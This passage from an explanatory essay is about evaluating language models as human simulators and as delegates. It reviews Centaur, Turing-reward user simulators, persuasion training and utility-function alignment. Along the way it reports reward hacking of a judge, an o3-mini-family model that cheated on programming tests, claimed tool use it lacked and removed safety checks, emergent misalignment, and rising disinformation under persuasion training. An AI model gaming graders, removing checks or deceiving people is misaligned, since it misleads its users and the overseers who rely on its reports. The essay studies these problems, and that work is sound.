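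The inspection decision requires only a forecast of the rate, so no model has to tell a lie. Other uses require the lies themselves, such as training a negotiator against an opponent who bluffs or testing a bank's fraud warnings with realistic scam messages. In these cases the model can lie convincingly without harmfully deceiving anyone, provided that the trainee has agreed to the exercise and the scam messages never reach customers. Developers also have to prevent the behavior from spreading to other uses, because a model that learns to persuade a simulated audience by deceiving it may do the same to real people.

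None of this is a reason for an agent acting for someone to lie as often as people do. If 40% of sellers hide faults, an agent buying a car for its owner should know that and have the brakes inspected. But that figure is no reason to hide a fault from the buyer when the agent sells its owner's car.

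## What happens when models are trained to match people

Developers can train models to match people as well as test how closely they do. An evaluator selects the best-scoring agent once, but training repeats that selection thousands of times, so a flaw in the score has a much larger effect on the model. Some developers fit models to choices people have already made. Others use a judge, usually a second language model, to reward replies that resemble a person's actual reply or could pass for it.

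### Fitting recorded choices

Centaur is the best-known model fitted to recorded choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained it on Psych-101, an earlier and smaller collection than Psych-201. Psych-101 contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The training had three steps:

1. The researchers wrote out each participant's session as text.
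2. Llama 3.1 70B, the model they started from, predicted this text token by token. They calculated log loss only on the tokens that recorded the participant's choices, so the model gained nothing from learning to write instructions.
3. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and adjusted a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number, to reduce the loss. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor.

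The table gives the average log loss on data the researchers kept out of training. The specialized models are ones psychologists built for the particular task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine game with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
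| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A loss of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of 64% (e^−0.44), compared with 56% for Llama. The gains are modest when measured in standard deviations, at 0.20 for new participants and 0.23 for logical reasoning.

The three-option game is a mild test of generalization because Psych-101 includes similar games with two options and with more than three. Logical reasoning is a better test because Binz and colleagues deliberately left such studies out of the training data. On those studies, Centaur's typical probability for the person's answer was only 19%, up from 15%.

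Predicting someone's next choice is easier when the model is given the earlier ones. The researchers therefore ran a harder test, in which Centaur played whole sessions with access only to its own past choices. In a game with two slot machines, its average score was 54.1, close to people's 52.8. In a planning game called the two-step task, it reproduced the mix of players who plan ahead and players who repeat whichever choice was last rewarded.

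Centaur also kept its scores on standard tests of ability, so training on millions of human choices, including bad ones, does not seem to have weakened it elsewhere. But nothing in the training pushes it to make better choices than people, because log loss rewards matching what they chose.

### Prediction without explanation

Cognitive scientists objected less to Centaur's predictions than to the conclusions its creators drew from them. According to *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025), an early draft of the Centaur article called the model the first true unified model of human cognition. The published version makes the more modest claim that a model able to predict behavior in many settings is a first step toward a unified theory.

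Orr and colleagues reject that claim too. They think a theory of cognition has to describe the mechanisms that produce behavior, which rules some behavior out. No serious theory of human memory allows memories to become easier to recall over time, but Centaur's method could fit data in which they do.

In four economic games, Centaur correctly predicted people's responses 64% of the time, but those of an artificial player only 35% of the time. The trained model is therefore specific to people, but the same training method would presumably have produced a good model of the artificial player if applied to that player's responses.

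*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) tests the argument with data by giving other language models a description of the two-step task without training them on it. Those models fitted people's behavior about as well as Centaur had, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. If models with such different training fit the data about equally well, the fit is weak evidence of how any of them, or people, make their choices.

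A company that only wants forecasts does not need an explanation. But it then has no theory for predicting where the forecasts will fail, so it has to check them against people in each new setting.

### Rewarding replies that seem real

A person in a conversation can say almost anything, unlike a participant choosing from an experiment's fixed options. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, compared several ways of training a model to write the next message a particular person would send. They used people's conversations with chatbots, from a dataset with participants in 75 countries, and discussions from 14 Reddit forums. They took nearly 1,300 people from each dataset and kept more than 100 of each group for testing.

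They began by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on real messages. They then continued with reinforcement learning. For each message to be predicted, the model received the conversation so far, some of the person's earlier messages and a short description of the person that another model had written. It wrote four candidate replies, a judge gave each one a reward, and the program calculated

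advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training made replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the four rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4.

The methods differ in what the judge rewards. Under the similarity reward, the judge compares the candidate with the message the person really sent. It scores from 0 to 1 how well the candidate captures the same content, and deducts for anything unsupported. Under the Turing reward, the judge sees the person's history and both replies in random order, and rates from 1 to 7 which of them the real person wrote. A 4 is a tie, and a higher score means the model's reply looks more like the real one. The reward is

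reward = [min(score, 5) − 1] ÷ 6

Wang and colleagues call the second method Turing-RL. They then showed 360 people pairs of replies, one from a real person and one from a model, and asked which the real person had written. The table shows how often participants picked the model's reply. Each figure is based on 600 judgments and has a margin of error of about five or six percentage points.

| Training | Chatbot conversations | Reddit |
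|---|---|---|
| Real messages only | 49% | 41% |
| Similarity reward added | 50% | 52% |
| Turing reward added | 57% | 50% |

Turing-RL also had the best scores from an automatic judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on both datasets. GPT-5, a far more capable model, scored little better than the untrained Qwen3-8B because its replies were long, hedged and recognizable as an assistant's. Rewarding the model for the probability it gave to the real message worked less well than the other two rewards.

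A reply can be convincing without being accurate. In one set of results for Turing-RL, the average similarity to what the person actually wrote was only 4.7% in chatbot conversations and 3.3% on Reddit. Models trained with the similarity reward did no better on this measure, so the low scores partly reflect how unpredictable conversation is. Still, a company could not use such a simulator to predict what a given customer will say next.

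### How each reward can go wrong

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A score usually correlates at first with the quality it is meant to measure, but strong pressure to raise the score favors whatever raises it most easily.

Under the Turing reward, a perfect imitation would win half of its comparisons with real replies, because the judge could only guess. Turing-RL won 57% in chatbot conversations, so the judge found its replies more convincing than real ones. The model trained with the similarity reward won 50%, which by this standard is closer to a perfect imitation. Suppose, for example, that a judge treats a spelling mistake as a sign of a human writer, and a fifth of real messages contain one. A model that puts a mistake in every message could win more than half of its comparisons,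 even though most real messages contain none.

Wang and colleagues saw this kind of reward hacking in early experiments, so their formula counts any score above 5 as a 5. The cap reduces the incentive but does not remove it, because a tie earns 0.50 and a score of 5 earns 0.67. The model can therefore still gain by seeming somewhat more human than the real person. A cap at 4 would have removed that gain. The researchers also warn that a simulator may learn to exploit blind spots in the judge.

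The similarity reward has a different weakness. Like accuracy per person, it favors the single most likely answer. A long answer can also score well by touching on many points, one of which may be right. This is probably why GPT-5 scored high on similarity on Reddit, even though the judge was supposed to deduct for additions. The Turing reward does not favor one answer when several seem equally real, but it does not reward variety either.

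Log loss on recorded choices is harder to game because a model can lower it on new data only by predicting better. The danger is that a developer may later let a model that has learned people's mistakes and lies act on an owner's behalf.

Combining several goals into a single score can also make a model worse at some of them. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, trained a model on ten simulation tasks, including negotiations in which each player has private information. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model became worse at keeping that information secret during training, because the reward did not directly cover secrecy. Their method, DITTO, has the judge write a criticism as well as a score. The model is then given the criticism and writes a second attempt, and training uses both attempts. DITTO preserved secrecy better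 and raised the average score on the ten tasks from 0.53 to 0.73, compared with 0.68 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.66 for GPT-5.4.

That average combines scores for matching people with scores for reasoning correctly. In one task, the model has to predict the wrong answer that a student with a particular misconception would give in mathematics, so it scores by reproducing an error. In three others, it has to work out what characters in a story believe, and it scores by being right, even where a human reader would lose track. The average could therefore rise because the model has become more like people or because it does better than they do.

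In *UserLM-R1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained simulated customers to stay in character and to resist manipulation, such as false urgency from a salesperson. On a measure of vulnerability to such tactics, where lower is better, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 14, compared with 86 for the original Qwen3-8B without reasoning and 31 with it. Real customers do give in to false urgency, but these figures do not include how often. A company that tested its sales agent on simulated customers this wary could underestimate how much pressure the agent puts on real ones.

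### Training to win people over

Sellers, candidates and publishers have more reason to train models to persuade people than to imitate them. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied how such training affects honesty. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 different personas, each of which compared two messages, explained its thoughts and chose one.

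The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's thoughts. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages against the product description, biography or article for false or misleading claims.

The table shows the results of text feedback. The gain is the number of percentage points above 50% in comparisons with the untrained model.

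| Task and harm | Model | Gain | Harmful messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, a material the product description did not mention. In a post about a bombing, it changed "at least 78" deaths to 80. Both models also produced more populist rhetoric and more encouragement of unsafe behavior.

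El and Zou conclude that competitive success comes at the cost of honesty. The figures support a weaker conclusion. Training usually made the models less honest, but dishonesty explains little of their success in sales. Llama's misleading pitches rose by about three in a thousand, while it won about 59 more comparisons in a thousand. With the simpler training method, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half with almost no gain in sales. In the social media task, Llama gained readers while its disinformation fell. The clearest case of the trade-off is Qwen on social media, where disinformation nearly tripled. (The pairs of figures in the study's abstract for sales and elections combine different models or training methods, so they do not describe any single model.)

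The trained Llama's product descriptions also persuaded people, who preferred them in 56% of 925 comparisons. A faithful simulated audience is therefore useful to dishonest sellers as well as honest ones. It lets a developer train a delegate to exploit people's weaknesses without using human participants.

### Whether human data spreads bad conduct

Models can also learn bad behavior from examples. Researchers found in 2025 that training an assistant on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, could make it malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. If ordinary human errors had the same effect, training on people's behavior would be dangerous even when the subject was harmless.

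Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first confirmed the effect with artificial data. After fine-tuning on 6,000 deliberately wrong answers about car maintenance, written by a model, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. They then used human-written material, including insecure functions from public software, wrong answers to mathematics questions, and questions and answers that were broken or violated OpenAI's content policy. For comparison, they used sound human code and good answers.

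Human data produced broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become partly incoherent or the starting model already misbehaved. When the researchers excluded versions that gave incoherent answers more than 5% of the time, fewer than 1% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, whichever human dataset they had used. A version of GPT-4o without safety training gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before fine-tuning and up to three times as often afterwards, while remaining coherent. Most of its misaligned answers were still of the same kinds as before, such as reckless instructions for dangerous activities.

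Surprisingly, bad examples in the human data were only slightly and inconsistently worse than good ones. Training on four datasets caused less incoherence and misalignment after GPT-4o minimally reworded them. These problems therefore seem to come partly from training a model on text unlike its own, and not from people's bad conduct.

This is reassuring about honest mistakes but less so about lies. Most of the human data consisted of errors or ordinary text, and Wang and colleagues do not rule out a stronger effect from clearly malicious examples. In a related experiment, they found that a model from the o3-mini family learned to cheat on programming tests about 80% of the time because its grader did not notice. The model gave no misaligned answers on the main test, but it more often pretended to have used tools it did not have and removed safety checks that blocked its task. Bad conduct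 can therefore spread to similar situations without making a model malicious in general. Nobody in these experiments trained a model on players who lie for money, which would be the closest test for an agent matched to people in games.

### Stated axioms instead of observed behavior

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, argue that developers should avoid training on observed behavior wherever they can. They describe alignment as reducing the distance between a model and a target. They call it empirical if the target is observed human behavior, and prescriptive if the target follows from axioms stated in advance. They object to empirical alignment before release, but accept changes to a finished model after people have inspected how it works.

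Some objections to training models to match people are statistical. People who agree to take part in a study differ from those who refuse. Participants also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, or to favor the first or last option in a list. A larger sample does not remove these errors, and training builds them into the model, where they are hard to separate from everything else it has learned. People's preferences also change as they use AI, so a model trained on last year's answers may match preferences that using the model has since changed.

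Most people accept transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, but many break it when they face a long series of choices. Rodemann and colleagues attribute this to people losing track, and argue that a model that copies the inconsistency does not serve the person's real interests.

They recommend a method that makes inconsistent answers impossible. After each answer, a program skips any remaining question whose answer follows from those already given. If someone prefers the train to the bus and the bus to the car, the program doesn't ask them to choose between the train and the car.

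The axiom makes the result consistent but not necessarily right, because the ranking depends on the order of the questions. Suppose the person would have chosen the car over the train. If the program first compares the bus with the car, then the car with the train, it ranks the bus first and the train last. If it starts with the train and the bus, it ranks the train first.

Axioms also don't settle most questions about how an agent should behave. An agent with perfectly transitive preferences can be selfish or dishonest, so someone has to add further rules. Rodemann and colleagues say axioms with broad social consensus are easy to find, but a developer can establish consensus only by asking people, which brings back the problems of sampling. They also acknowledge that training on human feedback has let small models do work that previously needed larger ones.

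Their main experimental example is weaker than it looks. It compares two ways of choosing words from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. The first produced text that was statistically closer to human writing (87 against 83 on a 100-point scale), while the second scored higher on an explicit formula for coherence and variety (90 against 82). Human raters found the second more coherent in 66% of comparisons. This shows that people do not always prefer the text that most resembles their own, but their ratings are also observed human behavior, so the example still relies on human behavior to judge the text.

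AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go without human games and surpassed an earlier version that had studied them. Go has winning as an agreed standard, but for an agent that handles money or messages, choosing the standard is much of the work. The argument against copying people does not apply to a simulator, which is meant to reproduce human behavior, although the warnings about unrepresentative samples do.

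### A human bias that helped training

One result appears to point the other way. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) improved assistant training by building in a known distortion in how people perceive probability. According to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, people give too much weight to extreme outcomes and too little to middling ones. For example, someone with a 60% chance of winning $50 and a 20% chance of winning $100 may act as if the chances were 50% and 30%.

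Developers can train an assistant offline, on a fixed collection of answers, or online, on new answers that the model writes during training. Online training gives better results but is slower. Liu and colleagues propose that it works better partly because its examples are closer to what people perceive the model as likely to produce. They then made two changes that bring offline training closer to the same perception:

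- Training compares the model with an older copy of itself. Humanline regularly replaces this copy with a more recent one.
- For each token, the program divides the model's probability by the older copy's. If the ratio falls below 0.22 or rises above 4.48, the token stops influencing the update. A token that has gone from 2% to 8% still counts, but one that has gone from 2% to 10% does not.

They prove that such limits, which standard online methods already use in a weaker form, are a special case of a procedure that imitates how people distort probabilities.

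On instruction-following tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won just over 15% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo after ordinary offline training and roughly 25% after humanline training, according to Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*. Humanline training matched the result of online training and, with one common algorithm, took less than a sixth of the time. On mathematics problems, a smaller model with humanline training reached 59% accuracy, the same as with online training, while collecting new answers 64 times less often. The method did not make up for poor data, and Liu and colleagues describe its success as an empirical regularity that is not guaranteed to hold.

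The evidence that the human bias itself caused the improvement is weak. Most of the improvement came from updating the older copy of the model, and without that step the results were as bad as with ordinary offline training. The limits on the ratio, the only part derived from distorted probabilities, closed the remaining gap. Both changes also keep each comparison close to the current model, which could help for reasons unrelated to psychology. That would explain the gain in mathematics, where human perception should matter little, at least as well as the human bias does. No one measured whether people distort the probabilities of sentences as they do those of gambles.

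Humanline uses a theory of how people perceive a model's answers to produce answers they prefer. Even if the psychological explanation is correct, the bias is in the training procedure, not in the assistant's decisions. It would be in the decisions if, for example, the assistant overrated long shots when investing its owner's savings.

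## How to score fidelity and soundness separately

A company may use one language model both to forecast how customers will react to a price and to negotiate that price with them. The model needs fidelity as a simulator but soundness, honesty and good forecasts of the customer as a delegate, so an evaluator has to start by identifying what the model is for.

The use matters even when the model is only a simulator. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) matches three kinds of validity to three uses. Predictive validity means the simulated answers agree with the same respondents' real answers, which a researcher needs when filling in a person's missing answers. Distributional validity means the answers have the right average and spread. Substantive validity means they preserve relationships, such as the difference between younger and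 older people. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues do not combine the three into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary and the total could hide a failure that matters for a particular use.

Researchers tested four models on a European survey of attitudes toward artificial intelligence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted individual answers better than GPT-4.1 mini, with a typical error of 0.54 against 0.60 on a four-point index covering almost 11,000 people. But GPT-4.1 mini reproduced the spread of opinion better. Its answers had 85% of the human standard deviation, compared with 54% for Claude, and their Wasserstein distance from people's answers was just over half of Claude's.

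### What people expect of a model that plays for them

An owner can decide how an agent should treat the owner's money, but the people the agent deals with also have expectations about its behavior. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) measured these expectations in two experiments with 2,658 people.

In the first, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated all 11 ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds in a dictator game. The researchers told about half of them that a person had chosen the division, and the others that the person had delegated the choice to a language model. Participants could earn a bonus by giving the most common rating, so their answers measure what they thought others would approve of.

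Both groups rated the equal split highest. But participants rated eight of the 11 divisions, those that gave the recipient £7 or less, as less appropriate when a model had chosen them. On a scale from −1 to 1, the drop was 0.21 for giving £4 and 0.20 for the equal split of £5. Part of the drop may come from a dislike of delegating such a decision at all. If people only wanted models to be more generous than humans, the rating for giving £5 should have fallen much less than the rating for giving £4.

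In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated rejections in the ultimatum game. They found it as acceptable for a model to reject a person's offer as for a human responder to do so. When the model made the offer, they found it no more acceptable than usual to reject a low one. But they found it more acceptable to reject an offer of more than half, perhaps because it seemed unfair to the person the model was playing for.

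People's behavior differs from the behavior they approve of. In the dictator game, people give away about 28% of the money on average, so an agent that matched them would fall well short of the equal split that participants rated highest. An agent that refuses unfair offers because its owner wants it to would not break any norm in this study.

But the ratings may not predict how people would react when their own money is at stake. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people rejected low offers more often, and high offers less often, when the offers came from an AI rather than a person.

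### Writing the standard as a utility function

To score soundness, an evaluator needs a standard that identifies the right choice in each game. Economists can write this standard as a utility function, a formula that gives each outcome a value. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) used such formulas in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* to estimate GPT-4o's apparent preferences and then to retrain it. The figures below come from the paper's February 2026 revision.

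The researchers had GPT-4o play three games with six sets of payoffs each, 50 times. They asked what it would do in each role and what it expected others to do. The table compares its answers with those of 112 people in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, where the second player sees the first player's move before choosing.

| | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first player | 30% | 97% |
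| Expects others to cooperate as first player | 33% | 53% |
| Returns cooperation as second player | 31% | 98% |
| Expects others to return cooperation | 28% | 67% |

GPT-4o's forecasts were too optimistic but much closer to human behavior than its own moves. An evaluator who scored only the moves would have underestimated how well GPT-4o predicts people.

As first player, GPT-4o cooperated at least 94% of the time whatever the payoffs. When mutual cooperation earned 75 points and mutual defection 30, half the people responded to cooperation by cooperating. Against people, cooperating first would have earned 47.5 points on average, and defecting would have earned 32. When the same outcomes earned 45 and 15 points, only 15% of people responded to cooperation by cooperating, so cooperating first would have earned about 15 points and defecting 22.5. GPT-4o's near-constant cooperation differed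 from people's play in both versions, but for a player who wanted points, it was a mistake only in the second.

Lu and colleagues summarized the choices in all three games with a formula that can be written as

utility = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player used the same strategy − α × other player's lead − β × own lead

where all the payoffs and leads are expected values. The parameter α measures envy, β measures guilt about being ahead, and κ measures a concern that Lu and colleagues call Kantian, which is to ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

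To see what β does, suppose the first player has cooperated. The second player can cooperate too, which pays both players 65, or defect, which pays the second player 90 and the first 10. If κ is zero, defecting is worth 90 − 80β to the second player, which is less than 65 when β is above about 0.31. The estimate of β was 0.24 for people and 0.61 for GPT-4o, so by this formula a typical person defects and GPT-4o cooperates.

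Lu and colleagues warn that the estimates describe GPT-4o's choices and should not be read as its true preferences. A model that follows a fixed rule, such as cooperating whenever possible, will still produce a value for β, but that value may not predict its choices under new payoffs. The estimates also differ between versions of the work. A later proposal by three of the researchers gives GPT-4o a β of 0.67 instead of 0.61, and an α of 0.18 instead of 0.04. Both versions support the finding of high guilt, but only the later one puts GPT-4o's envy close to the human level of 0.16.

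The researchers calculated which choice a given formula favored in each game, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of that choice with the reasoning written out. The formula for one version, *homo economicus*, included only the model's own payoff, while the formula for the other, *homo moralis*, also included the Kantian concern. Both versions' choices were more consistent with their formulas than the original model's were. Describing the preferences in a prompt had not achieved this improvement.

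The formulas also affected behavior outside the training games. Lu and colleagues simulated a market with two sellers, using one prompt that encouraged collusion and another that encouraged competition. Under the collusive prompt, the original GPT-4o set prices close to a monopolist's, *homo economicus* set lower ones, and *homo moralis* set the lowest. Under the competitive prompt, *homo economicus* charged the Nash equilibrium price and *homo moralis* charged much less. Customers would welcome those lower prices, but a shop owner might not want an agent that gives up profit. Like the axioms that Rodemann and colleagues recommend, a utility function makes a standard explicit, but someone still has to decide whose interests it should include.

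Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, propose a certification system based on this method. An independent evaluator would estimate a model's preferences from games. The developer would train it toward a published utility function, and the evaluator would then test it in settings left out of the training. A certificate would apply to one version of the model with a particular prompt, set of tools and task, and would lapse if any of these changed. Regulators could choose different standards for different jobs, such as competitive pricing for an agent that sells to consumers.

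The evidence that training on a few games carries over to other settings is encouraging but incomplete. Chen and colleagues report that the Kantian training raised GPT-4o's score for resisting attempts to bypass its safety rules from 0.22 to 0.84 but did not reduce its factual errors. They also took part in the original study, so their proposal does not independently support it.

### A procedure in seven steps

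The estimates of GPT-4o's preferences depend on one useful habit, which is to ask a model what it would do and what it expects others to do as separate questions. An evaluator can build a full test around it:

1. State the use and the standard. "Human-like" is too vague. A usable statement is "This agent buys cars for an owner who wants the lowest price, and it must not make false statements."
2. Choose items on which most people depart from the standard. On other items, a sound agent and a copy of the human majority make the same choice, so the test cannot distinguish them. A few ordinary items are still useful for checking that the agent understands the task.
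3. Ask for a forecast and a decision in separate conversations. The forecast question might be "Of 100 people in this position, how many would accept?" and the decision question "Do you accept on your owner's behalf?" If both are in one conversation, the first answer may influence the second.
4. Score each answer on its own scale. Compare forecasts with human frequencies, using log loss or the average error. For decisions, count how often the agent meets the standard, or how much its choices cost the owner.
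5. Count false statements separately. A lie can increase an agent's earnings, so a score that combined honesty with profit would let the agent make up for lying by earning more.
6. Check individuals and reasons as well as averages. A simulator may have the right total for the wrong people, and a delegate may suit the average owner but not its own.
7. Repeat the test on games that nobody has published, since a model may have read about the famous ones.

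### Two agents on ten items

Suppose an evaluator applies this procedure to two agents. The owner wants as much money as possible on average but does not allow lies. All ten items have two options, and most people depart from the standard on every one. The first eight are decisions about money, and the last two are messages to another person. The figures are invented.

| Choice that meets the standard | People who make it | A's forecast | B's forecast | A makes it | B makes it |
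|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept $20 out of $100 | 45% | 50% | 95% | no | yes |
| Abandon a failed project | 40% | 35% | 85% | no | yes |
| Take an even chance of winning $15 or losing $10 | 35% | 40% | 80% | no | yes |
| Choose the same way when only the wording changes | 30% | 25% | 90% | no | yes |
| Switch to a cheaper but identical insurance policy | 35% | 35% | 75% | no | yes |
| Use the base rate when judging a risk | 20% | 25% | 70% | no | yes |
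| Order the most profitable number of newspapers | 25% | 30% | 65% | no | yes |
| Cooperate first when half of people would return it | 45% | 40% | 10% | no | no |
| Report a losing coin toss truthfully | 45% | 50% | 90% | no | yes |
| Tell a buyer about a car's fault | 45% | 45% | 85% | no | no |

Suppose the evaluator gives one point for each choice that matches the human majority and one for each choice that meets the standard. Agent A matches the majority ten times and never meets the standard, so it scores 10 out of 20. Agent B matches the majority twice and meets the standard eight times, so it also scores 10. An agent that tossed a coin would score 10 too, because every choice on these items earns one, and only one, of the two points.

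Changing the weights makes the totals differ, but the winner then depends on the weights. A wins by 60 to 44 if matching people counts for 60% of the score, and B wins by 56 to 40 if it counts for 40%.

Separate scores are much more informative:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast error | 4 points | 45 points |
| Sound decisions | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Honest messages | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

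Agent A predicts people's behavior well but makes bad decisions when acting on their behalf. Agent B usually makes sound decisions, but it predicts that other people will meet the same standard. Its forecasts are therefore far worse than guessing 50% every time, which would give an average error of 13.5 points.

That assumption also explains B's one unsound decision. In the cooperation game, B expects second players to take the larger payoff for themselves, so it defects. Half of them would have returned its cooperation, so with the payoffs of 75 and 30 described earlier, defecting would earn the owner about 15 fewer points on average. The evaluator could repeat the item with the human frequencies in the prompt. If B then cooperates, its problem is forecasting, not decision-making, and the developer could supply it with A's forecasts.

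The honesty score also helps the developer avoid accepting B on its overall result. B meets the standard on eight of the ten items, but it hid a car's fault from a buyer. Better forecasts would not correct that, so the developer should not let B write to customers yet.

A real test needs many more items. An agent that makes seven of eight decisions correctly could plausibly have a true success rate between 47% and nearly 100%. To estimate a rate like this to within five percentage points, the evaluator would need about 170 items.

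### Looking behind the answers

Two agents can also make the same choice for different reasons. In *Position* (2026), Cherep, Singh and Maes give the example of two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by finding shared interests and the other by making threats. An evaluator who scores only the discount would rate them equally. Cherep and colleagues argue that evaluators should study the agent's actions along the way and vary the setting to see how its behavior changes.

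In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) designed a reason-based test for simulators. They showed 94 Indian women three ideas for sunscreen products. The women rated how likely they were to buy each one on a five-point scale, then explained why. A language model sorted the explanations into seven kinds of reason, such as price, safety and trust in the evidence, and marked each kind as a reason to buy, a reason not to buy or absent.

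The researchers then trained a simple statistical model to predict the ratings. Its average error was 0.86 points when it had only facts about the woman and the product, and 0.63 when it also had her reasons. The reasons therefore contained information about the ratings that her background did not.

Simulated reasons had the opposite effect. On 30 difficult cases, the average error was 1.28 points with the women's own reasons, 1.76 with no reasons and 2.28 with reasons generated by a language model. Shuffling the real reasons among the women gave an error of 1.85, which was still lower than with the generated ones. The language model often repeated the product's selling points. For example, one woman doubted that plant ingredients could protect her skin, but a simulation might list the natural ingredients as a reason to buy. A company that relied on such a simulation could advertise a feature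 that was putting customers off.

The women explained their ratings after giving them, so some explanations may be rationalizations. The test still detects simulated reasons that do not fit people's choices, though it cannot establish what caused those choices.

Scoring reasons and conversations usually requires a judge. A language model judge may score pleasant behavior higher than realistic behavior. *HumanLLM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in scenes where characters display documented psychological tendencies, including unattractive ones. The study compared GPT-5-mini's scores with those of three human experts on 100 scenes. Judges either gave an overall impression or answered a checklist of specific behaviors.

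| What the judges scored | Experts' average | GPT-5-mini's average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall human-likeness | 84.6 | 53.8 | 0.43 |
| Overall fidelity to the character | 83.1 | 65.4 | 0.61 |
| Checklist for each tendency | 38.4 | 37.8 | 0.90 |
| Checklist for how tendencies combine | 72.1 | 75.8 | 0.88 |

The overall scores run from 0 to 100 and the checklist scores from −100 to 100. In one scene, a character defensively blamed outsiders for a failure, as the scene required, but received an overall score of 5, partly for a "lack of empathy". With the checklist, the judge instead had to decide whether the character attributed the failure to external causes, which a judge can do without approving of the behavior.

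Wang and colleagues credit the improvement to value-neutral questions. But the checklists were also much more specific than the overall ratings, which would make agreement easier whatever the judge's values. A checklist of equally specific questions about good and bad behavior would have separated the two explanations, but the study did not include one. Language models also wrote the scenes and the behavior expected in them, so a high checklist score means only that a character fits a psychological description. Establishing that real people behave that way would require a comparison with them.

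Neutral questions are useful for delegates too, because the evaluator can apply a different standard to the same answer. For example, an evaluator can ask "Did the seller mention the worn brakes?" about a simulated sale or a real one. An answer of "no" may be correct for a simulator, but it is a failure for a delegate.

### What a good fidelity score permits

Even a simulator that does well on all these tests may be wrong about the next question. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, distinguish two ways of dealing with this risk. In heuristic validation, researchers show that a model resembles people on some tasks and then use it in place of people on related ones. In statistical calibration, they also collect human answers to the new question and use them to correct the model's answers.

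Heuristic substitution gives a reliable estimate only if two conditions hold. The model must not have been trained on the kind of scenario the researchers want to generalize to, or its score on the test scenarios will be too optimistic. Its errors must also leave the particular estimate unchanged, which is a stronger requirement than that they be small. Suppose a model overstates the donations of one party's supporters by $1 and understates those of the other party's by $1. If the groups are the same size, the overall average is right, but the difference between the parties is off by $2.

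Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate produced an estimate with a bias of about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Researchers could rule out such errors by collecting the human answers, but then they would not need a substitute for them.

Calibration accepts that the model is biased. For an average, one version of the correction is

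corrected average = human average + λ × (model's average for new people − model's average for the people studied)

where λ determines how much weight the model gets. Suppose 200 people donate $4.00 on average. The model predicts $5.00 for these people and $5.20 for 10,000 others from the same population. With λ = 1, the corrected average is $4.20. The model overstates donations by $1.00 among the people studied, but a constant error like this appears in both of its averages and cancels out. What remains is its prediction that the new people are slightly more generous than those in the small sample.

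The gain depends on how well the model predicts individuals. If model predictions are practically unlimited, the variance of the corrected average for n people is

[Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, f) + λ² Var(f)] ÷ n

where Y is a person's answer and f is the model's prediction. This is lowest when λ = Cov(Y, f) ÷ Var(f), which reduces the variance to (1 − r²) Var(Y) ÷ n, where r is the correlation between answers and predictions. The human sample is then worth n ÷ (1 − r²) people. With a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 people are worth about 1,333. With the correlation of 0.197 that Peng and colleagues found for digital twins, they are worth only about 1,040.

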